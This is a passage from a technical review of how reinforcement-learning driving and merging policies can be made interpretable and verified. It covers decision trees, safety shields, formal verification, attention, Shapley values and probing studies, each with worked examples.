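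Each leaf holds a short formula for each output. A leaf for merging might set the acceleration to 0.1 × gap − 0.3 × closing speed + 0.2. The designer fixes how many inputs a leaf may use, and training selects which ones. During training, the policy explores by drawing its action from a bell curve around the formula's value; afterwards it uses the value itself. Paleja and colleagues trained the trees with soft actor-critic, which also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied.

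The tree they explain in words lands a simulated spacecraft. One of its paths applies when the left leg is off the ground, the sideways velocity is above −0.07 metres per second and the rotation rate is above zero. It sets the main engine to 2.1 × tilt + 0.2 and the side engines to 9.8 × tilt − 0.5. At a tilt of 0.1 radians, the main engine is set to 0.41 and the side engines to 0.48. An engineer can check each number or edit a threshold directly. But trees with one input per leaf averaged only 190 points on this task, where 200 counts as a successful landing. Allowing two inputs per leaf raised the average to 258, and allowing all eight raised it to about 300.

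### Trees against neural networks in simulated driving

Both papers test the trees on keeping to a curving lane and on smoothing traffic on three closed circuits: a one-lane ring, a multi-lane ring and a figure of eight where the cars cross paths. On the rings, one automated car shares the road with 21 simulated human drivers. The reward depends on how close the average speed of all the traffic comes to a target. These are the average scores over five training runs, with the number of parameters in brackets:

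| Task | Tree, two inputs per leaf | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 458.5 (125) | 474.7 (127) | 467.9 (407) | 478.2 (69,377) |
| One-lane ring | 121.9 (125) | 121.8 (151) | 121.8 (709) | 121.7 (77,569) |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,280.4 (205) | 646.4 (221) | 1,239.5 (3,266) | 1,011.9 (83,458) |
| Figure of eight | 1,088.6 (125) | 868.4 (103) | 1,077.7 (1,021) | 1,104.3 (73,473) |

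Paleja and colleagues report that the trees outperform neural networks by up to 33 per cent with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters. The 33 per cent is the tree's lead over the average of the three networks on the multi-lane ring. The tree leads the best of them by 3 per cent, and that network has only 16 times as many parameters. The 300- to 600-fold reduction is relative to the large network, which was far bigger than some of these tasks needed. In lane keeping, a network with 127 parameters outscored the tree with 125. The tree's benefit therefore comes more from its structure than from its size.

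Reinforcement learning was not always the best way to train a tree. A 46-parameter tree trained to imitate the large network averaged 1,113.8 on the figure of eight, higher than any other method. The same approach reached only 395 in lane keeping.

The 2023 paper adds two simulations closer to merging. In a model of Interstate 94 in Michigan, the car joins from the first of three ramps and leaves at the last exit. Its 19 inputs are its own progress, lateral position and speed, and the distance and speed of the cars ahead and behind in each of four lanes. Over ten test runs, a tree with four leaves and two inputs per leaf, 49 parameters in all, had the highest return and attempted no unsafe lane changes. A network with 862 parameters also attempted none. One with 46 attempted 13, and one with 71,426 attempted three and had one collision. (SUMO prevents real collisions, so the researchers counted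 any braking harder than 10 metres per second squared as one.)

Small changes to the tree had large effects. With one input per leaf, the four-leaf tree attempted 30 unsafe lane changes. Picking the best of five trees after ten runs each probably makes the method look better than it is. On a model of Interstate 280 in California, where lanes split, appear and end, two of the trees scored significantly higher than the networks, again over ten runs. One of those trees had two leaves, so it controlled the car with a single comparison and a few short formulas.

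Paleja and colleagues also ran a tree on physical robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. Fourteen small robot cars drove around a figure of eight, and the tree controlled one of them while a screen highlighted the comparisons and the leaf in use. This showed that the policy could run on real machines and that people could watch its decisions live, but it did not test whether the tree drove better than a network or whether viewers understood it.

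The 2023 user study tested understanding more directly by having thirty-four people work out by hand what a policy would do, given its inputs. Each participant made three calculations with a tree, three with the same kind of tree written out as paragraphs, and three with a neural network. Participants were more accurate with the tree than with the network. They were also faster with the tree and the paragraphs, and rated both as more interpretable. Accuracy did not improve with a picture of the traffic or with practice, and people did best on their first attempt.

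This shows that people can follow the tree's arithmetic, which is useful for tracing a particular decision, but not that they understand the policy. Someone can multiply a gap by 0.1 without knowing why the car accelerates there. The comparison also puts the network at a disadvantage, because an engineer would run a network on a computer and never multiply it out on paper. A more informative test for merging would be whether people can predict which gaps the car will not merge into, or find a fault that the researchers planted.

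A readable tree also needs inputs with a clear meaning. On the closed circuits, the trees receive the positions and speeds of numbered vehicles, so a node might compare vehicle 9's position along the circuit with a threshold. That comparison is easy to follow, but its purpose is obscure. The Interstate 94 inputs are much better, because the distance to the car behind in the next lane clearly matters for a merge. If the input were a camera image, comparisons of single pixels would be meaningless, so a perception system would first have to supply distances. If those distances were wrong, the tree would apply a readable rule to the wrong situation.

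Paleja and colleagues accept that harder driving tasks may need trees too large for end users to interpret. A single decision would still be easy to follow, since a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten comparisons to reach one. But the policy as a whole would be hard to understand. To find out whether the car ever accelerates towards a stopped lorry, an engineer would have to check up to 1,024 formulas, which is better done with software.

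### A network that chooses among safe manoeuvres

In *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning*, Kamran, Ren and Lauer kept the neural network but gave the decision to merge to a conventional planner. Every tenth of a second, the planner checks whether the ego vehicle could merge safely. It pessimistically assumes that the nearest driver approaching the merging zone accelerates at 4 metres per second squared up to 15 metres per second, and that the nearest driver beyond the zone brakes at the same rate to a standstill. The ego vehicle must clear the zone half a second before the approaching car could enter it, and must be able to stop half a metre short of the car ahead. If a path meets these conditions, the planner takes it.

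If the approaching car is 30 metres from the zone and travelling at 10 metres per second, it will arrive in 3 seconds at a steady speed, but in 2.2 seconds in the worst case. The ego vehicle must therefore be clear within 1.7 seconds instead of 2.5.

The network chooses between behaviours only when no safe path exists and the planner prepares to stop before the zone. Every 0.6 seconds, it selects one of three ways to give way. The "progressive" mode keeps the speed up and postpones braking in case a gap opens, the "defensive" mode slows gently towards a stop, and the "cooperative" mode roughly holds the current speed until the situation is clearer. All three must satisfy the same stopping constraint and differ only in how heavily the planner penalises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. This division resembles the one between Desires and hard constraints in the 2016 design, but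 the network has far fewer choices.

The car merged because the worst-case check succeeded, so an engineer can explain that decision exactly. It is less clear why the car kept its speed up on the approach. The network controlled the speed and may have inferred that a driver would make room. The researchers compared networks that received different lengths of history. With only the present moment as input, the average crossing took 15.9 seconds and the discomfort score, based on jerk above 5 metres per second cubed, was 7.45. With 2.4 seconds of history, the figures were 14.1 seconds and 1.08. The network evidently learned something from how the other cars had been moving, but its outputs don't show what it learned.

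The researchers also compared the trained network with simpler ways of choosing a mode. These are the results for traffic at 8 metres per second in which 70 per cent of drivers cooperate:

| How the planner gives way | Average time | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Always progressive | 9.2 s | 26.9 |
| Always defensive | 12.2 s | 7.6 |
| Random choice of mode | 9.1 s | 13.8 |
| One neutral comfort setting | 12.8 s | 1.4 |
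| Trained network | 9.4 s | 1.7 |

The network was nearly as fast as the options that felt reckless and nearly as smooth as the neutral one. When 10 per cent of drivers cooperated, it was only half a second faster than the neutral setting. It had no collisions in any evaluation run, but the alternatives obey the same safety constraints, so training improved speed and comfort while safety still depended on the planner.

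The simulated drivers could also exceed the worst case that the planner assumes. The simulator draws their preferred speeds from a normal distribution with a mean of up to 15 metres per second and a standard deviation of 2. In the fastest traffic, about half of them therefore prefer to drive faster than the planner assumes possible. They can also brake at 10 metres per second squared, while the planner assumes at most 4. The proof therefore does not cover all the traffic in the tests, so the absence of collisions is partly an experimental result.

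### A shield that corrects speed and steering

A shield lets the policy propose any action and intervenes only if the action fails a safety check. *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (Hegde and Bouroche, 2025) describes one for connected cars, which share their positions and speeds by radio. Five times a second, a learned policy chooses whether to move left or right, follow the lane, speed up or slow down. A conventional controller turns the choice into steering and acceleration, which the shield checks 15 times a second. The shield is decentralised because each car runs its own.

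To limit speed, the shield uses a control barrier function, a formula for the remaining safety margin:

$$h=\Delta x-(\tau v+\text{buffer})$$

Here Δ*x* is the distance to the car ahead, *v* is the ego vehicle's speed and τ is a time gap of 0.5 seconds. The shield makes the smallest correction to the speed that satisfies

$$h_{t+1}\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h_t$$

With η = 0.0325, the margin may shrink by at most 3.25 per cent per step. If the margin is 10 metres and the ego vehicle's speed is steady, the margin may shrink by 0.325 metres in one step of a fifteenth of a second, a closing speed of up to 4.9 metres per second. At a margin of 2 metres, the limit is just under 1 metre per second. The car can therefore approach quickly from far away but has to match the speed of the car ahead as the margin runs out.

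For lane changes, the shield applies the same condition to the cars ahead and behind in the target lane. If either check fails, it steers the ego vehicle back to the centre of its current lane, even halfway through the manoeuvre.

In 100 test runs on a simulated on-ramp, the policies with the shield never crashed. The comparison policy, based on the 2021 multi-agent planner described earlier but without a safety layer, averaged 6.3 crashes in light traffic and 5 in moderate traffic. This is good evidence that the shield prevented crashes in this simulator, although no crashes in 100 runs is still compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 3 per cent. Average speed with the shield was slightly higher in light traffic (28.4 against 27.7 metres per second) and slightly lower in moderate traffic (26.5 against 27.3).

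"Moderate" traffic meant only four to eight cars, with starting positions 50 metres apart. Hegde and Bouroche left out denser traffic, where merging is hardest, because it might not offer enough opportunities for safe lane changes. In Bouton and colleagues' traffic, which moved at 5 metres per second, a half-second time gap is 2.5 metres. A 4-metre car would need at least 9 metres of free road before this shield let it in, so it could not edge into a smaller gap to persuade a driver to yield.

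An engineer can log the proposed speed, the corrected speed and the margin that forced the correction. This log fully explains braking imposed by the shield, but when the policy itself chooses to brake, the log shows only that the shield had no reason to intervene.

### A shield written as lane-change rules

Many shields are large tables that list the permitted actions for every situation, and these are hardly more readable than a network. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turned such tables into layers of small decision trees. Their method starts from a model of the traffic and calculates the risk of each action *a* in situation *s*, which is the probability of breaking a safety rule within *n* steps if the car takes that action and then always the safest one available:

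$$\text{risk}(s,a,n)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\ \text{risk}(s',n-1)$$

The shield permits an action if its risk does not exceed a chosen threshold, which was zero in the highway tests. One tree sorts situations into four classes. A situation is safe if every action is permitted, critical if only some are, dangerous if every action is too risky, and unsafe if the car has already broken the rule. In a dangerous situation, the shield chooses the least risky action. A second tree shows which actions the shield permits in a critical or dangerous situation. To explain why the shield blocked an action, a diagram shows the most likely sequences of events that would have ended in a violation.

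The simplest highway has two lanes and one other car, which drives in the right lane slightly more slowly than the ego vehicle. All speeds are fixed, the ego vehicle can only change lanes or carry on, and it must keep 20 metres away from the other car when they share a lane. The published trees amount to these rules:

1. If the distance to the other car will remain large after another step, the situation is safe.
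2. Otherwise, if the ego vehicle has already broken the safety distance, the situation is unsafe.
3. Otherwise, if the ego vehicle is in front of the other car, the situation is safe.
4. Otherwise, the situation is critical. In the left lane, the ego vehicle may not move right. In the right lane, it must move left.

Suppose the ego vehicle is in the right lane, 24 metres behind the other car, and gains 5 metres per step. One more step would leave 19 metres, so rule 1 does not apply. The distance is still legal and the ego vehicle is not in front, so the situation is critical and the ego vehicle has to move left. A passenger could understand this explanation, and it is faithful because the trees reproduce the shield's table exactly. On a two-lane highway where the ego vehicle can also change speed, the trees contain another simple rule, which forbids changing lanes when a car is alongside.

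The trees grow quickly as the driving becomes more realistic. Their sizes here are numbers of nodes:

| Highway | Entries in the shield's table | One tree for everything | Tree that sorts situations | Average tree of permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
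| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

On the largest highway, layering means that someone looks at about 100 nodes instead of 555 and follows one path through them, but 100 nodes are still too many to show a passenger. The trees also depend on hand-defined inputs, such as the distance that would remain after braking. Rieder and colleagues found that another such input for special cases would drastically shrink the largest sorting tree, but defining it takes detailed knowledge of the task. They measured explainability by tree size and have not yet tested the trees with users.

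Even a complete understanding of the shield does not explain how the policy chooses among the actions the shield permits. In a safe situation the shield permits every action, so if the car stays behind a slow lorry for ten minutes, the tree shows only that it was allowed to. When the shield permits only one action, it fully explains that action, because the policy had no alternative. An engineer could therefore measure how much of a drive the shield explains by counting the moments when it permitted only one action.

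### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a range, not just the inputs that somebody tested. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes proofs about single decisions from proofs about sequences of decisions.

For a single decision, the engineer specifies a set of situations *X* and a set of forbidden outputs *Y*, and a solver determines whether any *x* in *X* gives an output in *Y*. For a merging policy, *X* might be every situation in which the green car is less than 10 metres behind the ego vehicle's entry point, and *Y* might be hard braking. The solver either finds a situation in which the policy brakes hard or proves that there is none. A counterexample is useful because the engineer can replay it.

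The calculation is short for a tree because each leaf applies to a box of inputs, and a linear formula reaches its highest value at a corner of the box. For example, the merging leaf from earlier sets acceleration to 0.1 × gap − 0.3 × closing speed + 0.2. If it applies to gaps of 0 to 10 metres and closing speeds of 0 to 5 metres per second, its highest acceleration is 0.1 × 10 − 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 = 1.2 metres per second squared. Repeating this for every leaf proves a limit for the whole policy, and Paleja and colleagues show that the work grows only in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of inputs.

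For neural networks the exact problem is NP-hard, so in the worst case the time needed grows extremely fast with the size of the network. Many tools therefore calculate bounds on the output, which is fast but can give a range wider than necessary. Suppose two units both output *x*, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but simple bounds treat the two units separately and give a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the range of *x* in half narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5, and further splits narrow it more, but splitting each additional input in half doubles the number of cases. Other tools only bound the probability of a forbidden output.

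A policy can pass every check on individual decisions and still crash, because small errors add up over time. Proving that it never crashes requires a model of how the traffic responds, and Marzari and colleagues explain that the traffic's movements must be known or conservatively bounded. The bounds widen rapidly. If the green car travels at 10 metres per second and may brake or accelerate at up to 4 metres per second squared, its possible positions span 4 metres after one second and about 35 after three, which is more than the 30-metre gap in the earlier example.

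Shields and barrier functions make this easier by checking a simple rule instead of the whole network. Marzari and colleagues caution that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". If engineers learn the barrier function from data, for instance, they must verify that function as well. The survey adds that researchers have so far demonstrated shields with long-term guarantees mainly in small tasks with discrete choices. In every case, the guarantee also depends on assumptions about the other drivers:

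| Method | What it assumes | What could break the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre catalogue | Others accelerate or brake at no more than 4 m/s² and drive no faster than 15 m/s | An approaching car at 17 m/s, or an emergency stop ahead |
| Decentralised shield | Every car is connected and shares its state without delay or loss | A car without a radio, or a lost message |
| Trees for the simplest highway | The other car keeps a fixed speed in its lane | The other driver speeds up or changes lane |

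Such failures can happen even in a simulator. On the three-lane highway with variable speed, Rieder and colleagues saw a few crashes during training even though the shield followed its rules. Those rules were correct only for their traffic model, which did not match the simulator exactly.

Allowing for a wider range of behaviour from other drivers makes a guarantee more robust but the car more hesitant. A car travelling at 10 metres per second stops in 12.5 metres if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and in 6.25 metres if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. To cover the harder stop, the manoeuvre catalogue would have to exclude some merges that it now allows. The ego vehicle already hesitates when the green driver slows to make room, because the planner assumes that the driver might accelerate at any moment. It can enter only once such acceleration would no longer cause a collision.

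## What attention weights, feature attributions and probes reveal about trained policies

To find out why a trained network merges when it does, engineers have to examine the network itself. The easiest way is to record values it already calculates, such as the weight it gives each surrounding car. Changing an input or an internal value and observing the effect gives stronger evidence.

### Attention over surrounding cars

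Some planners contain an attention layer, which controls how much each car's data contributes to the next step of the calculation. Wan, Li and Kusari (2024), in *Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making*, added one to a planner trained with PPO on a simulated three-lane highway. The planner receives data on the ego vehicle and up to six neighbours, namely the cars ahead and behind in its own lane and in the lanes on either side. For each car *j*, the network computes a "key" $k_j$ and a "value" $v_j$, which are both short lists of numbers. It also computes a "query" *q* from the ego vehicle's data. The weight on car *j* and the output of the layer are

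$$w_j=\frac{\exp\big(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}\big)},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j w_j v_j$$

where *d* is the length of a key. The weights are positive and add up to 1. If $q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ is 2 for the blue car, 1 for the green car and 0 for the ego vehicle, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Planners often run several of these calculations side by side, called heads, each with its own learned queries, keys and values.

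Wan and colleagues plot the attention weights during one change from the right lane to the middle lane. The weight on the car ahead in the target lane rose gradually as the ego vehicle prepared to move and peaked during the lane change, while the weight on the car ahead in the old lane fell. Across all the lane changes they examined, the weight on the car ahead in the target lane was also higher when that car was closer. The rise may therefore reflect a shrinking distance and have little to do with the decision to change lanes. Comparing the weight with its value at moments when the same car was equally close but the ego vehicle stayed in its lane would help separate the two explanations.

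Wan and colleagues then ran a causal-discovery algorithm, which looks for cars whose attention weights remain correlated after accounting for the other cars. Before left lane changes, the algorithm linked the ego vehicle to the cars ahead and behind in the target lane. The researchers conclude that the ego vehicle's action depends causally on those cars, but this goes further than their evidence. The algorithm received only recorded attention weights, so it can at best describe how the weights depend on one another. The researchers did not test whether the lane change still happened when a car was removed.

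Adding attention also changed the driving. In 100 test runs, the planners with attention generally came within one second of a collision more often than the original network, although the version with two attention heads travelled furthest without a crash. The planners with attention had started by imitating the original network but ended up driving differently, so their attention weights can't explain the original network's decisions.

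### Attention in agents with different rewards

Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, asked a narrower question, which was whether the reward affects where a network's attention goes. They compared three agents with the same architecture and training data, all of which scored about 97 per cent for accuracy on recorded scenes from Waymo, the robotaxi company. The "basic" reward only penalises collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The "minimal" reward adds 0.2 for progress and subtracts 0.2 for leaving the planned route. The "complete" reward has further terms for comfort and speeding, and a penalty based on the time to collision (TTC) in seconds:

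$$-0.2\,\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\text{TTC}}{1.5}\right)$$

At 0.75 seconds from a collision, the agent therefore loses 0.1 per step.

Across 50 recorded scenes, the minimal agent placed 33.5 per cent of its attention on the points that mark the planned route, compared with 16.4 per cent for the complete agent. The basic agent, which receives no reward for following the route, placed only 7.1 per cent there, but that figure comes from just three scenes. The complete agent's attention to other vehicles rose with its collision risk. In the 31 scenes where that risk varied enough to test this, the correlation averaged 0.29. Pooling every moment from all 50 scenes gave a correlation of only 0.09, because the scenes differ in their usual levels of risk and attention.

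The paper claims that the TTC penalty creates a "vigilance prior", a habit of monitoring other vehicles even when there is no threat of a collision. In 16 of 26 comparable scenes, the complete agent attended more to other vehicles during calm moments. The average increase of 151 per cent covers only those 16 scenes; in the other ten, the difference was absent or reversed. If each agent were equally likely to attend more in any scene, the complete agent would still do so in at least 16 of 26 scenes about 16 per cent of the time. The complete reward also adds the comfort and speeding terms, so even a real difference might not come from the TTC penalty.

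Engineers could still use such a comparison to check whether a new reward term has changed the network at all. Benabdelouahad and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that attention explains the agents' decisions.

### Testing attention by deleting cars

Their caution follows from the formula, which multiplies each weight by a value, so a large weight need not mean a large effect. Suppose the values in the earlier example are single numbers, 0.1 for the blue car and −2 for the green car. The blue car then contributes 0.67 × 0.1 = 0.07 to the output, and the green car contributes 0.24 × −2 = −0.48. The green car has about a third of the blue car's weight but about seven times its effect. Later layers may also discard a contribution. In a network with several attention layers, the earlier ones may already have mixed one car's data into another's.

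Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, measured how often attention identifies the objects that matter. They took more than 80,000 simulated scenes, deleted one object at a time and recalculated the plan. If *v* is the planned speed with every object present, $v_{-o}$ the planned speed without object *o*, and $D_o$ the average distance between the two planned paths, the object's relevance is

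$$R_o=\max\!\left(\frac{|v-v_{-o}|}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{D_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

An object counts as relevant if $R_o$ exceeds 1. The researchers then ranked the objects by attention and flagged those above the first sharp drop in the ranking. These are the results for the method that found the most relevant objects, which adds up attention across all heads and layers:

| Road | Relevant objects found, when there was one | Relevant objects found, when there were two | Flagged objects that were relevant |
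|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, one lane each way | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Junction, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Junction, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

The last column covers scenes with one flagged object and uses a stricter threshold than the other columns, so no single setting achieves both sets of figures.

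The middle column matters most for merging, because entering a gap usually depends on both the car ahead of the gap and the car behind it. A method that always found exactly one of two relevant objects would score 50 per cent, and attention did slightly worse. In one junction scene, attention picked out the car directly ahead, which was leaving the junction, and missed a car crossing the ego vehicle's path.

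The planner in these tests, PlanT 2.0, learned by imitating a rule-based driver that adjusts its speed to the car ahead. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this training explains the planner's focus on that car. The objection also applies to merging policies trained by reinforcement learning, but the percentages may differ because such policies might distribute their attention differently.

Part of the low precision also comes from the strict definition of relevance, which counts an object as irrelevant even if it changes the planned speed by 1.5 metres per second. The researchers needed a high threshold because PlanT's output depends on the order in which the input lists the objects, which is itself a reliability problem. In 1 per cent of cases, reordering the list alone changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second.

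Researchers can also intervene closer to the attention layer. *VLG-Drive* (2026) replaced selected image features with an average, recomputed the trajectory, and found that the plan depended on a small set of features along the car's path. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) describes raising the attention on one chosen vehicle and measuring how the trajectory changes. Both tests would work on a merging policy that uses attention, though neither of these planners is a merging policy.

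### Shapley values

Deleting one car at a time can miss a car that matters. Suppose that the green car and a lorry close behind it both stand in the way of a merge, and an engineer runs the policy with each combination of the two:

| Vehicles in the input | Probability of waiting |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Green car only | 0.9 |
| Lorry only | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Deleting the lorry changes nothing, and deleting the green car lowers the probability by only 0.2. Yet together they raise it by 0.8.

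Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide that 0.8 between them. They average the effect of adding each input over every order in which the inputs could arrive:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big]$$

Here *F* is the set of all inputs, *C* is any subset without input *i*, and *v*(*C*) is the output when the policy has only the inputs in *C*. With two inputs there are two orders, so the calculation is short:

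$$\phi_{\text{green}}=\tfrac12\big[(0.9-0.1)+(0.9-0.7)\big]=0.5,\qquad \phi_{\text{lorry}}=\tfrac12\big[(0.7-0.1)+(0.9-0.9)\big]=0.3$$

The lorry now gets credit for being able to block the merge by itself. Shapley values are the only way of dividing credit that satisfies four fairness conditions. The credits must add up to the total change, inputs with identical effects must get equal credit, an input that never changes the output must get none, and the credits for a weighted sum of outputs must be the same weighted sum of the separate credits. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a widely used method for estimating Shapley values.

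An engineer can delete a car from the input but can't delete only its speed, because every car has some speed. To calculate the contribution of that speed, the engineer has to decide how the policy would act without knowing it. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, show that this choice can change the calculated contribution. Their example is an automated car at a junction, where a road sign gives the direction and distance to its destination. Two versions of the car behave identically when the whole sign is legible, and here both turn right. If the car would choose at random without the direction, whatever the distance, the direction gets a credit of 0.5 and the distance gets none. If it would also turn right after reading only the distance, each gets 0.25.

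### Correlated traffic and repeated decisions

When an input is hidden, Beechey and colleagues average the policy's action over the situations it normally encounters that match the known inputs. Other researchers draw the hidden values without regard to the known ones. The two methods can give very different results in traffic because speed, spacing and density tend to change together.

Suppose that half of the traffic is slow with short gaps, and the other half is fast with long gaps. A policy merges whenever the gap is long and ignores speed. On one occasion it merges into a long gap in fast traffic:

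| How the engineer fills in hidden values | Credit for the gap | Credit for the speed |
|---|---|---|
| From situations that match the known input | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Independently of the known input | 0.5 | 0 |

The first method gives speed half the credit because the gap can be inferred from speed, even though the policy never uses speed. A faulty policy that ignored gaps and merged into any fast traffic would get the same credits. This method would therefore miss the shortcut described earlier, in which a policy uses speed as a substitute for spacing.

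Drawing values independently would expose the fault, but it would also mean running the policy on combinations that never occurred in training, such as slow traffic with long gaps. *ReShap* (2026) warns that masking inputs carelessly can create such situations and make the attributions unreliable.

A merge also consists of many decisions, and an input can influence one of them without affecting the merge's outcome. At Beechey and colleagues' junction, the left and right routes are equally long, so the sign determines which way the car turns but not how far it travels. In a merge, the green car's speed might determine whether the ego vehicle enters ahead of it or behind it, without changing when the ego vehicle reaches its goal.

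To attribute the outcome, their method hides an input at the moment under study, then lets the car continue with full information. If a planner decides every half second, hiding the green car's speed once may barely change the outcome, because the planner receives it again at the next step. The attribution would then be close to zero, even if hiding that speed for the whole merge would lead to a crash.

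In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), the same researchers showed that applying Shapley values to the estimated return explains that estimate as a prediction but does not explain the agent's behaviour or performance. This clearly applies to the critic in a PPO planner, which does not choose the action. In deep Q-learning, the action does depend on the Q-values, but only on the differences between them. An input that raised the Q-values of "merge" and "wait" by the same large amount would get a large Shapley value for each without affecting the choice between them.

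Like Gajcin and Dusparic's search for misleading cues, calculating exact Shapley values requires every subset of the inputs, which quickly becomes impractical. Explaining a single decision by Alizadeh and colleagues' highway network would take about 134 million subsets. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train a second network to estimate the values for any situation. They prove that this network would give exact values if it were flexible enough and training found the best possible solution, but a real network only approximates them. A simpler option is to treat all the numbers about one car as a single input. With eight neighbouring cars, this leaves 256 subsets, but the effect of a car's speed can no longer be separated from that of its distance.

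### Attributions for highway and merging decisions

In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-Based Automated Driving Agent in Highway Simulations*, Bellotti, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2023) applied attention and SHAP to an agent that overtakes in simulated highway traffic. The two methods highlighted different cars. Attention concentrated on the area close to the ego vehicle, while SHAP assigned the most importance to the distance along the road to the second-closest vehicle, followed by the third-closest. The researchers attribute the difference to the network's structure, in which the attention layer comes first and deeper layers choose the action. They take the difference as a sign that the agent anticipates traffic further ahead.

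That is plausible, but the two distances are not independent, because the second-closest car can't be nearer than the closest. Depending on how the software fills in hidden values, it may have tested impossible arrangements of traffic.

The analysis was more clearly useful for finding a fault. Near the end of a run, the agent failed to overtake the last two vehicles, and Bellotti and colleagues suggest that this was because it had no other vehicles further ahead to use as a reference. Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk (2022) also used attributions for debugging in *Attributation Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Based Highway Driver*. They collected a very large number of decisions from a highway planner and looked for inputs whose influence contradicted human intuition.

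*On Trustworthy Decision-Making Process of Human Drivers* (2022) reports SHAP values at the beginning, middle and end of the decision in 796 merges. Its network predicts what human drivers do, so the values show which of six inputs were useful for predicting their behavior. A merging policy trained by reinforcement learning could rely on quite different inputs.

### Reading predictions with a probe

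A network may also calculate something useful that it never outputs, such as where the green car will be in two seconds. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity, can test for this. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon and colleagues asked whether driving policies predict other cars' movements, and whether the policies' plans depend on those predictions.

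The data came from Waymo's public recordings, which are nine-second scenes sampled ten times a second. The simulator could not handle scenes with traffic lights or overpasses, which left about 90,000 of the more than 400,000 scenes. One policy learned by imitating the recorded drivers in up to 80,000 scenes. Another learned by PPO in simulation, from up to 10,000 scenes and a billion steps. Each policy has more than a million parameters.

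The probe divides the area around the ego vehicle into an 8-by-8 grid of squares 12.5 metres wide. For a given car, it predicts which square the car will occupy one, two, three or four seconds later. It computes a weighted sum of the network's activations for each square and picks the square with the highest sum. A car's present position and speed already allow a fair guess, so the researchers trained a second probe on the raw inputs and compared the two. They scored both with F1, which penalises missed cars and false alarms, and averaged it over the squares so that rarely occupied squares count as much as busy ones.

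For the PPO policy, more training scenes improved the driving but not the readable predictions. The last two columns give the probe's lead over the raw inputs, in points on a scale of 100:

| Training scenes | Reached the goal | Hit a vehicle | Lead at 1 second | Lead at 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.1% | 9.1% | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 87.5% | 6.0% | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 98.9% | 2.3% | 5.6 | −0.8 |

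The final policy reached its goal 98.9 per cent of the time, but it may not have learned to look well ahead. Its internal activity was no better than the raw inputs for predicting other cars four seconds ahead, and only 0.6 points better at three seconds.

The network may still encode such a prediction in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. It may also work without one, since a policy that chooses a new action every tenth of a second can react as the traffic changes. Either way, a high score does not show that a policy makes long-range predictions.

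The imitation policy's probes scored below 10 for other cars and above 50 for the ego vehicle's future position, so the policy's plan was far easier to read than its predictions of other traffic. With more training data, the probe's advantage grew for cars that would soon be close to the ego vehicle, but it did not separate nearby cars that were approaching from those moving away.

The grid is also coarse for studying merges. A lane is about 3.5 metres wide, so a car can change lanes without leaving its square. The 30-metre gap from the earlier example is less than two and a half squares long.

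### Missing cars and late recognition

Jeon and colleagues also removed other cars at random from 10,000 scenes that the policies had not trained on. When the ego vehicle was alone, it left the road more often and made less progress towards its goal, even though driving should be easier on an empty road. The policies had evidently come to rely on other cars for something unrelated to avoiding them. For instance, a policy might use other cars as a guide to where the road goes. The effect shrank with more training data but did not disappear.

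For runs that ended in a collision, the researchers then compared the probe's signal for each square before the crash with that square's average over whole runs. For the imitation policy, the signal was weak and spread out four, three and two seconds before the crash, and it became concentrated near the ego vehicle only in the last second. If the policy had anticipated the danger, the signal near the ego vehicle should have risen several seconds before the crash. The PPO policy showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that many squares had too few cases to analyse.

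Jeon and colleagues consider this too late to avoid a crash, but that depends on speed. At 10 metres per second, a car braking hard can stop in the 6.25 metres calculated earlier, so one second's warning of a stationary obstacle could be enough. At 20 metres per second, the same braking takes 25 metres, but one second's warning leaves only 20.

Studying only crashes also exaggerates the pattern of late recognition, because a policy that recognised a dangerous car early would usually avoid it, so the run would not be in the sample. Comparing the crashes with near misses would show whether late recognition is more common in crashes.

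### Changing a prediction inside the network

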